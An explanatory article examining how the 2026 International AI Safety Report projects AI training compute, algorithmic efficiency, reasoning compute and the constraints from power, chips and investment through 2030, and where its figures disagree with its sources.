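# How the International AI Safety Report constructs capability trajectories to 2030

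## What is the International AI Safety Report, and what does it say about 2030?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring expert assessment of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how people might manage those risks. General-purpose AI systems can do many kinds of task. Examples include the chatbots that write prose, answer questions and produce computer code. The series began with the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A preliminary edition followed in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second full edition, the 2026 Report, came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit on AI in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Section 1.3 of the 2026 Report, "Capabilities by 2030", covers how the technology might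 develop.

The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a report on the state of the science, and the United Kingdom, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. The UK government's announcement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), limited the report to summarising existing research and ruled out policy recommendations.

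Because the Report was restricted to existing research, its writers did not build their own forecasting model for the figures about 2030. They took the record of past computing power from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps data on AI models, and the measurements of task length from researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The restriction had loosened a little by 2026. In that year's foreword, Bengio describes drawing on new research by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, and by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that does economic and policy research. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents the OECD's scenarios and came out on the same day as the 2026 Report.

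### Who writes it and who reviews it

A team of more than 30 wrote the 2026 Report, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers under Bengio (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A secretariat, most of it in the UK AI Security Institute, handled the administration. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations.

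None of these readers has a veto. Under the founding rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair had the final decision on content and wording, including when the panel could not agree. Members who still objected could have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules also required the writers to state where experts agree and to explain where and why they disagree. In the 2026 edition, the writing team, led by the chair, had full discretion over the text, and the panel gave only technical feedback. A government that nominates a panel member has therefore not endorsed section 1.3.

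Some of the reviewers have a stake in the subject. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 Report, and section 1.3 cites Meta's and OpenAI's investment plans as evidence that computing power will keep growing. The OECD has a nominee on the panel and also supplied the scenarios. The main protection against undue influence is that the writers could accept or reject any comment.

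The United States is missing from the 2026 panel. In July 2025, the membership list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page still included a nominee from the US Department of Commerce. When the report was published, Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. The absence is mostly symbolic because panel members have little formal power.

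The series is easily confused with the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that report covers health, education, human rights, culture and the economy as well as AI science. The 2026 Report focuses more narrowly on risks from the most capable systems, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work.

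### The basic concepts

Developers train an AI model by having it process an enormous body of text, images or other data while an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside it to reduce its mistakes. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one addition or one multiplication). Bengio and colleagues report that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. One chip doing a million billion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, so developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in parallel for weeks or months.

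Computing power also helps after training. Inference is the process of running a trained model to answer a question, and inference-time scaling means letting the model use more computation at that stage to improve its answer. The 2026 Report illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that responds immediately answers "a sugar cube". A model that first writes out intermediate steps considers and rejects a pencil and a candle before answering "a coffee bean", but writing out these steps takes more computation for every answer.

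Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If better methods cut the number of chips needed to train an equally good model from 900 to 300 in a year, efficiency has tripled. Bengio and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but scores higher on a range of tests. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, so a developer that doubles its physical compute and triples its efficiency raises its effective compute sixfold.

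Scaling laws are observed patterns that link a model's compute, data and size to its prediction error (roughly, how badly it guesses the next word of a text). If, to use invented numbers, every tenfold increase in compute cut the error by a tenth, an error of 2.0 would fall to 1.8 after one increase and to 1.62 after two. Scaling laws have held while models grew about a millionfold, and companies plan very large investments around them. But they are only patterns in past data, and they could fail at untested scales. Prediction error also doesn't measure usefulness. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws.

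Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, to measure and compare what models can do. FrontierMath, for instance, is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems, the hardest of which take leading mathematicians hours or days. The best systems scored under 2% when it appeared in 2024, and GPT-5 reached about 25% in 2025. Test questions are tidier than real work, so a model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build a working application.

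The time horizon, intended as a more intuitive measure, is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. If a system succeeds at 80% of the software tasks that take a skilled programmer half an hour, its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. The best systems in the 2026 Report had a horizon of about two and a half hours at 50% success but only 20 to 30 minutes at 80%. The horizon's doubling time was about seven months over the six years to 2025. At that pace, a horizon of 30 minutes at the end of 2025 would grow to four hours after 21 months and to 64 hours, or eight working days, by early 2030. Researchers now have trouble measuring long horizons because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

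### What section 1.3 contains

Section 1.3 opens with the inputs to AI development. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, report that each year training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold, algorithmic efficiency has improved two- to sixfold, and training datasets have grown 2.5-fold. They judge it technically feasible for this growth to continue until about 2030. The summary box gives a 125-fold increase in compute by 2030, and the main text gives roughly 3,000-fold. Fivefold annual growth produces a 125-fold increase in three years and a 3,125-fold increase in five, so the two figures probably apply the same rate over different periods.

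The International AI Safety Report has much less evidence for its capability projections. It extends the seven-month doubling in the length of software tasks AI can complete, which gives tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The success rate would still be 80%, which the report considers too low for unsupervised use in many professions. It also cites a survey in which experts gave even odds that AI would solve 75% of the undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2030. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Experts disagree about how far the gains will carry over to fields such as law, where automatic checking is usually impossible.

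The International AI Safety Report then turns to bottlenecks and gives money the most weight. A leading training run already cost around $500 million in compute alone, the next generation might cost $1 billion to $10 billion, and investors could pull back if the revenue fails to appear. In a technical supplement on the physical limits, the writers conclude that electricity and chip production will probably not stop the growth before 2030, and that developers have ways around a shortage of good text, though these work best where answers are easy to check. They discuss AI systems that help with AI research under the same heading, which is odd because such systems could speed progress up as well as disappoint. They also note that adoption tends to trail capability. For example, medical AI that matches doctors in a research setting often needs another three to five years to reach wide use.

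The OECD's four scenarios appear only after all this. Each describes AI in 2030 and a pathway that leads there, and none has a probability assigned to it.

- In "progress stalls", AI in 2030 quickly does a range of tasks that take people hours, but it still makes things up and needs detailed instructions and checking.
- In "progress slows", AI is a useful assistant that can operate a computer, remember what matters and correct its own errors over longer tasks, but it cannot robustly learn new skills.
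- In "progress continues", AI works like an expert collaborator and completes many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month, with people setting the general direction.
- In "progress accelerates", AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and pursues broad goals on its own, while robots mostly still lag behind human workers.

The executive summary gives three possibilities instead of four: progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. It combines the two pessimistic scenarios, which obscures an important difference, since a world in which AI stays roughly where it was in 2025 would call for different plans from one in which it improves steadily but more slowly than before. The conclusion of the 2026 Report lists four scenarios again.

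The input projections estimate how much computation and data developers could use for AI by 2030, and how much more efficient their methods could become. The scenarios describe what AI might be able to do by then. Section 1.3 gives no formula for deriving the scenarios from the projections. Scaling laws cannot provide one, because a lower prediction error does not show whether a model can run a month-long project. Particular abilities can also appear abruptly. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, with no gradual improvement beforehand from which to predict the change.

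The "progress continues" scenario assumes that compute and data keep growing without reaching a serious limit before 2030. But this growth would not guarantee continued progress, because one route to the "progress stalls" scenario is diminishing returns from larger training runs. Progress could stall even if developers built every data centre they have planned and reached the projected compute figure.

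The scenarios also differ from the time-horizon trend, which extrapolates measured performance and is therefore neither an input nor a scenario. On that trend, AI would complete software tasks of several days by 2030 with an 80% success rate. In the "Progress continues" scenario, AI completes professional tasks of about a month in many fields, but no success rate is specified.

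## How does the report project computing power and algorithmic efficiency to 2030?

Bengio and colleagues project computing power by extending its past growth rate of about fivefold a year. They project algorithmic efficiency the same way, though its growth rate is much less certain. They do not project the computation that models use for reasoning.

### The totals for training compute

Section 1.3 has three totals for 2030: a 125-fold increase in its summary box, a 3,000-fold increase in its main text, and a 10,000-fold increase in the technical supplement.

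The 3,000-fold figure assumes five years of fivefold growth (5⁵, or 3,125), starting from the largest models of "today", about the end of 2025. Bengio and colleagues cite two Epoch AI sources for it. The first is the dashboard *Trends in AI*, whose 5 November 2026 version still shows compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The second is *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024), in which Sevilla and Roldán recommend four- to fivefold annual growth as the baseline for expectations, before adjusting for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

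So the main text uses the top of the range in one of its own sources. Over five years, fourfold annual growth gives a 1,024-fold increase, about a third of the 3,125-fold increase from fivefold growth. Both rates are defensible because they describe different groups of models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that compute has grown 4.4-fold a year for all notable models since 2010, while the fivefold rate covers only the leading language models since 2020. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) projects that the largest models of 2030 will need 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. Fourfold growth would produce that increase in five years, and fivefold growth in about four years and four months.

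The 10,000-fold figure comes from *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Sevilla and others at Epoch AI, and starts from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Hobbs and colleagues reproduce a chart from that study, and the note beneath it gives the growth rate as fourfold a year. At that rate, compute reaches 10,000 times GPT-4's level after about 6.6 years, in late 2029. The figure differs from the 3,000-fold figure because it has an earlier starting point and a lower growth rate.

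But the two figures are inconsistent. Fivefold annual growth from 2023 to 2030 would give 5⁷, or about 78,000 times GPT-4's compute, rather than 10,000 times. The difference matters for the supplement's argument about chips. Bengio and colleagues write that chip production could support a training run 100,000 times larger than GPT-4's, which is far above 10,000 but not far above 78,000.

The 2026 Report neither explains the 125-fold figure nor cites a source for it. Three years of fivefold annual growth would produce it, but three years from the Report's publication is early 2029. Four years would give 625-fold. Growth of about 2.6-fold a year for five years would also give 125-fold, but nothing in section 1.3 suggests that anyone expected such a sharp slowdown. The lack of explanation is unfortunate because the summary box is the part a busy official is most likely to read, and its total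 is 25 times smaller than the one in the main text.

Fivefold annual growth has also come from a combination of more chips, better chips and longer training runs, and these trends may not all continue. Epoch AI estimates that training time for leading language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027 (with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029). Once runs stop getting longer, annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers made up the difference with more chips. Two years at the old rate and three at the new one would give an increase of roughly 1,100-fold by the end of 2030. Supply may limit how many more chips developers can add. Epoch AI points out that the top companies have been expanding their computing power faster than the world as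 a whole, which they can't keep doing once they hold most of it.

### Where the efficiency figures come from

The claim that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year rests on one study. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same prediction error. (Ho works at Epoch AI and was in the writing group of the 2026 Report.) The team collected published test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and tested another 25 models themselves. About 230 models had enough detail to use, and the main analysis kept at most three from any one paper. Each result measures how well a model predicts text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a collection researchers have long used for this purpose.

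Their starting point was a scaling law:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the prediction error, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. A, B, α and β are constants. Increasing N or D shrinks one of the last two terms, which lowers the error.

Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the year of publication. If a model from 2022 has the same size and data as one from 2016 but makes fewer errors, they attribute the difference to better methods. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so reductions in the parameters and data needed to reach a given error rate multiply. For example, if each halved every 16.8 months, the compute needed would halve every 8.4 months.

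The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula, testing each by leaving out each model in turn and predicting its error from the others. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a fixed level of error halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year, with an interval from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Rounding these figures gives the 2026 Report's central estimate of threefold and its range from two- to sixfold.

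The range therefore reflects statistical uncertainty about a single average rate. A reader of section 1.3 could easily think that efficiency doubled in some years and rose sixfold in others, because the main text gives only the range and the central estimate appears near the end. The summary box also presents the two- to sixfold range as a projection, although Ho and colleagues offered limited insight into the future and their data end in 2023.

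The uncertainty may be wider still. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best-performing versions of the formula, the median barely changed, at 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, equivalent to an annual improvement of 256-fold to 1.6-fold. The top of this range is not a credible forecast, but the widening shows how much the narrower interval depends on choosing one formula.

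The study also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out improvements that developers add afterwards, which can be large. Hobbs and colleagues cite an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions using reinforcement learning. Human raters preferred it to a predecessor 100 times its size. A threefold annual gain in pretraining could therefore understate how quickly developers learn to get more from the same compute.

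### What the upper bound would mean

Bengio and colleagues write that if efficiency keeps improving at the upper bound of current estimates, developers could match a given level of capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. They cite no source for this range, and it is too low for that rate. Improving sixfold a year for five years gives a saving of 6⁵, or 7,776-fold, and the saving passes 100-fold after about two years and seven months. Even the central estimate of threefold a year gives 243-fold over five years. Over three years, the period that the 125-fold compute figure seems to assume, the upper bound still gives 216-fold.

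A 10- to 100-fold saving over five years implies annual gains of 1.6- to 2.5-fold, which is close to the lower bound. The writers may have meant the lower bound, or they may have discounted the trend for reasons they don't give. They offer the figure to regulators as a reason to write rules that can survive rapid change, but it understates the upper bound by a factor of nearly 80.

The table shows what each rate would imply after five years. The third column is for a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute today. The last column shows the growth in effective compute if physical compute also rises 3,125-fold.

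| Annual efficiency gain | Gain after five years | Compute needed for the same capability | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 32-fold | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 100,000-fold |
| 3-fold | 243-fold | 4 × 10²³ FLOP | 760,000-fold |
| 6-fold | 7,776-fold | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 24 million-fold |

Section 1.3 gives no total for effective compute, but Ho and colleagues calculated one for 2014 to 2023. They extended their efficiency trend over those years and got a 22,000-fold gain. Physical compute had grown about a millionfold, so effective compute had grown about 22-billion-fold. Physical compute accounted for slightly under two-thirds of that growth on a logarithmic scale, and its share of the projected growth to 2030 is similar at the central rate.

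The researchers cautioned that they did not observe a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, anywhere in their data. They also warned that the study gives no compelling evidence that a developer could match a very large model with an extremely small one by applying every modern method. This warning applies directly to the third column of the table, especially its bottom row.

### Do efficiency gains depend on scale?

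Multiplying the two trends gives the growth in effective compute only if the trends are independent. A better method must reduce compute by the same proportion in a small training run as in a huge one, and researchers must keep finding new methods at the same rate regardless of how compute changes.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether the savings depend on scale. Neil Thompson of MIT co-wrote both this study and Ho's. The researchers trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than twofold. Combining them reduced it 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM, a design that was standard before 2017, although multiplying the individual savings would have predicted 21.7-fold. The researchers estimated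 from the wider literature that innovations they hadn't tested would add less than another tenfold. In total, they could account for savings of less than 100-fold at small scale, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated.

Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced the LSTM after 2017. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the gap to about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, and it keeps widening as compute grows. The other improvement that depends on scale is a better division of compute between a bigger model and more data. Researchers at first recommended using too little data, a mistake that wastes more compute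 as runs get larger. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct for 2023.

This matters for a projection because the measured gain in efficiency can depend on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Suppose an old method needs 10 times as much compute as a new one in a small run and 100 times as much in a large run. A developer adopts the new method in 2018 and scales up from the small run to the large one over the next five years without inventing anything. Efficiency over those years would rise tenfold if measured against the old method, but would not change if measured against the new one. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about real data, where progress can look exponential relative to one algorithm and be zero relative to another.

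A projection to 2030 starts from today's models, which already use transformers and divide their compute sensibly. If much of the historical threefold yearly gain came from enlarging transformers, multiplying the growth in physical compute by another threefold a year counts some of the same progress twice. The 243-fold figure would then be too high, unless developers find new methods that improve with scale as the transformer did. The assumption of a threefold yearly gain also fails if compute stops growing, because efficiency gains that need larger training runs would stop too. A slowdown in chip supply or funding would therefore reduce effective compute by more than the table implies.

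This evidence depends on a long extrapolation to 2023, because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial model. Gundlach and colleagues also don't know how each developer divided its compute between model size and data. Their reconstruction reaches only 3,360-fold, well short of the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Some of that shortfall may be due to an error in the earlier estimate. They cite Whitfill (2025), who argues that correcting for the way compute and efficiency rose together could cut measured progress by about a factor of ten.

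Hobbs and colleagues leave open whether limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress. They cite Josephson (2025) for the view that the most important innovations bring little or no benefit in small systems, and Barnett (2025) for the view that limits on compute would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Both views could be right, because researchers might keep discovering methods with modest amounts of compute even if those methods help only in enormous training runs.

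### Computing power for reasoning

Besides inference-time scaling, developers now use extra computation to train models to reason, usually through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training reinforces the steps that lead to correct ones.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the effect of inference-time scaling with a graph of results from s1, a model that Muennighoff and others described in 2025. As s1 used more computation before answering, its scores rose substantially on AIME 24, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. The model stayed the same, so training compute figures would not reflect the improvement.

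Section 1.3 has no numerical projection for this kind of scaling and gives no reason for leaving it out. The s1 graph compares different amounts of computation for one model at one time, so it contains no trend to extend. A trend would have needed more history, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, little more than a year before the evidence for the 2026 Report closed. It's also hard to decide what to project, because the same model can have many different scores depending on how much computation is used per answer, and that amount is chosen to suit the task and the customer's budget.

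Even the supply of inference is difficult to express as one number. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year before November 2026, while the raw computing capacity of the chips grew 2.6-fold. A projection based on chip sales alone would have missed more than half of the increase.

Hobbs and colleagues estimate that the compute used for reasoning training is growing tenfold a year and suggest that it could reach a ceiling in 2026. Reasoning training is part of a developer's total training compute, which they expect to grow only fourfold a year. Once reasoning takes up nearly all of that total, it can't grow faster than the total.

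The logic is sound, but the date is uncertain because it depends on reasoning training's starting share of total compute. If compute for reasoning training grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold, that share rises 2.5-fold a year. A share of 10% would take about two and a half years to reach 100%. To get there in one year, it would have to start at 40%.

There is also little evidence for the growth rate. OpenAI claimed a tenfold increase in reasoning training between two of its models, o1 and o3, which it released four months apart. The chart in the OECD paper projects that increase forward, and its note describes the result as illustrative. A tenfold increase every four months is a thousandfold increase every year, whereas the text gives a tenfold annual rate. At the faster rate, even a share of 1% would reach the ceiling within ten months, so the 2026 date fits that rate better.

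Researchers measured many of the current capability trends, including the latest part of the trend in task length, while reasoning training was growing faster than developers can sustain. Some of that progress may therefore have been a one-off gain, regardless of when the ceiling arrives. Hobbs and colleagues note that specialised chips and more efficient training could soften the slowdown.

### From lower error to useful abilities

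If all of the input projections come true, researchers can use scaling laws to estimate how far prediction error would fall. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in compute cuts error by a tenth. A 3,125-fold increase in compute would then cut error by about 31%, and a 760,000-fold increase in effective compute by about 46%. A government could not work out from either percentage whether AI will be able to do a specific task, such as auditing a company's accounts.

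The 2025 Report, which the UK government published, already acknowledged this gap. Its graph of scaling results uses training loss (prediction error), and it notes that researchers disagree about how far benchmark scores reflect real-world usefulness, partly because some models have trained on the answers.

Evidence suggests that scale improves more than word prediction. Hobbs and colleagues report that larger models have scored predictably higher on benchmarks over the past decade, including tests in which an AI system has to act inside a complex digital environment. *AI Cartography* (2026) separates benchmark scores into a general factor shared across many tests and factors specific to particular tests. The general factor improves strongly with scale, but some of the specific factors barely improve. A forecaster could therefore predict the average score in 2030 quite well and still be wrong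 about an important ability.

This problem became a public dispute in 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it marketed as its largest model. Hobbs and colleagues cite accounts from people involved in its development, suggesting that the extra size, data and compute brought smaller gains than before. On LMArena, where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one, users didn't prefer GPT-4.5 to an updated version of the older GPT-4o. Yet OpenAI charged $150 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of GPT-4.5's output and $10 for GPT-4o's. When OpenAI later released GPT-5, users didn't prefer it to either model.

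The evidence against a slowdown is that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both improved substantially on a range of benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 99.6% on problems from a high-school mathematics competition, compared with 42% for GPT-4o, and 86% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 70% for GPT-4o. User votes may also have reflected tone rather than ability, since many people found GPT-5 reserved and missed the warmth of GPT-4o. Some of the experts the OECD consulted added that many users might not notice the gains, because they may not use AI for complex coding, competition-level mathematics or expert-level science.

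Both sides draw stronger conclusions from GPT-5 than the evidence supports. OpenAI hasn't published its training compute, and Bengio and colleagues think it was probably lower than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI charged half as much for GPT-5's input as for GPT-4o's, which could mean GPT-5 is a fairly small model, although companies also cut prices for other reasons. If GPT-5 was no larger than its predecessors, its high scores are evidence that better methods and more reasoning training improved it, and its cool reception doesn't suggest that larger training runs have stopped helping.

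GPT-4.5 is the better test of scale. Its technical gains matched the scaling laws, but OpenAI still withdrew it. Hobbs and colleagues raise a similar possibility for the years to 2030, that larger training runs will keep improving prediction but stop producing abilities people will pay for. One model isn't enough to show this, particularly one so expensive to use, because a cheaper GPT-4.5 might have found plenty of customers.

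The closest thing to newer evidence is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. On Epoch AI's dashboard for November 2026, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. For scale, Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, two ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, though Claude led by three on software engineering.

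These rates suggest that models without reasoning kept improving, but at less than half the speed. Epoch AI describes the rise since September 2024 as linear, so there is no sign yet of the slowdown that a ceiling on reasoning training in 2026 might have caused. But the comparison can't isolate the returns to pretraining, because models without reasoning benefit from better data and methods as well as more compute, and reasoning models may also gain from stronger pretraining. For a cleaner test, a developer would have to train a much larger model and release it without reasoning training, which companies have little reason to do after the reception of GPT-4.5.

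## Can power, chips, data and investment support that growth?

The International AI Safety Report judges that power, chips and data can probably support the current growth in training compute until about 2030, but that nobody knows whether investors will keep paying for it. Evidence from 2026 mostly supports both judgements. However, the main study behind the judgement about power, chips and data allows for a much smaller increase than the 3,000-fold figure in the main text of section 1.3.

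### The largest feasible training run

In that 2024 study, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla and others asked how large a training run one company could carry out by 2030 under each of four constraints: electricity, chip production, training data and latency (the unavoidable delays in moving results between chips). For power and chips, they estimated the total supply, the share one company could obtain, and how much computation that share could support in two to nine months. Most of the inputs were uncertain, so they gave each one a low, middle and high value and combined them in a simulation.

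| Constraint | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power, several linked sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
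| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |

(The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit for comparing computing power.)

Given all the constraints, the researchers concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That figure matches the fourfold annual trend and is the source of the technical supplement's 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4. The researchers expected power to be the first limit and chips the second. The low estimates for power, chips and data all fall short of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so any one of them could end the trend before 2030 if its low estimate proved correct.

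The 2026 Report relies on this study to argue that compute can keep growing at its current rate, but the Report's 3,000-fold increase doesn't match the study's estimates. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be only 400 times larger. A 3,000-fold increase would reach 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is above the study's central estimate for chips and close to the top of its range for power. Even from a starting point of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would reach 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, still above 2 × 10²⁹.

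By contrast, the 125-fold increase in the summary box would lead to about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, well within what the study considered feasible. Bengio and colleagues don't explain this figure, but their evidence supports it better than the other one.

Epoch AI has become somewhat more optimistic since 2024. Its report *AI in 2030* argues that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all keep growing to 2030. It projects a 1,000-fold increase in training compute from 2025, which would mean a run of about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP if Grok 4 is the starting point. That is still only a third of what the 3,000-fold figure requires.

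### Power

Sevilla and others estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, including its share of networking and cooling, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would require 5,000 times as much computation. But the researchers expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that gain, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is enough for around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

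They then estimated the supply of power. American data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024, which would reach 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Web services, cloud storage and other uses would take 60 GW and leave 30 GW for AI. A company that had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one training run would have 8 GW for the run.

That is only 2 GW more than the run needs, and the 80% looks high. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that AI developers and their customers split their power use roughly equally among training, experiments and inference. A company that kept to this split would have 3.3 GW for training. It could pause its experiments during a big run, but taking computing power from inference would disrupt its service to customers.

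However, AI companies have obtained power much faster than the 2024 study assumed. Its central estimate implied that North American AI capacity would grow 47% a year, from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 9.5 GW at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic alone will have 5 to 6 GW each by then, though some of that may be outside North America. OpenAI had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW two years later. It expects to have 10 GW or somewhat more in 2027.

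Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW. They think American efforts to build power infrastructure and connect data centres will probably be enough to support runs of about 10 GW. A run at the top of their range would need 60% more power than that.

They also cite a Forecasting Research Institute survey, whose median forecast is that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. American power stations produced 477 GW on average in 2023, and 7.4% of that is about 35 GW. A single 10 GW training run would use more than a quarter of that 35 GW while running.

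The power stations themselves are affordable. Sevilla and others estimated that by 2030 the power supply would cost about 40% as much as the chips it served, and that companies could build gas and solar plants in under two years. Connecting plants to the grid takes longer. In 2024, new American power plants waited an average of five years for a connection. At that rate, a plant that joined the queue in 2027 would connect in 2032. Transmission lines took about ten years and often met political opposition, and a transformer could take two years to arrive.

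A company can avoid some of this delay by putting its data centre next to a power plant. Amazon did so at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, with a contract for up to 960 megawatts. Two utilities challenged the arrangement because they thought Amazon was avoiding its share of grid costs, and they wanted to limit the supply to 300 megawatts.

These obstacles haven't yet stopped the largest sites from growing. Developers can turn empty land into a working data centre in under two years, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest site it lists, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 GW of capacity. If the trend continued, the largest site would pass 6 GW in about two years and 16 GW in a little over three.

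The 16 GW site is implausible because Sevilla and others expected all the data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest US cluster, to reach only about 10 GW combined by 2030. Developers will more likely spread their biggest training runs over several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini Ultra. The sites would only need to exchange updates after each batch of training data, and the fibre-optic links would cost little compared with the chips.

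### Chips

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100s, or the equivalent in newer chips. According to Epoch AI, that is about as much AI computing power as manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

Sevilla and others expected the main limits on chip production to be packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into a single unit, and the manufacture of high-bandwidth memory. Silicon wafers were less of a problem, since Nvidia's H100 chips planned for 2024 needed only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them.

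The researchers projected that the number of AI chips produced would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that new chips would get 44% faster each year. Together, these imply that new computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts actual growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year, which is well within that range, though down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of Nvidia chips. Nvidia is also no longer the only large supplier, as Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

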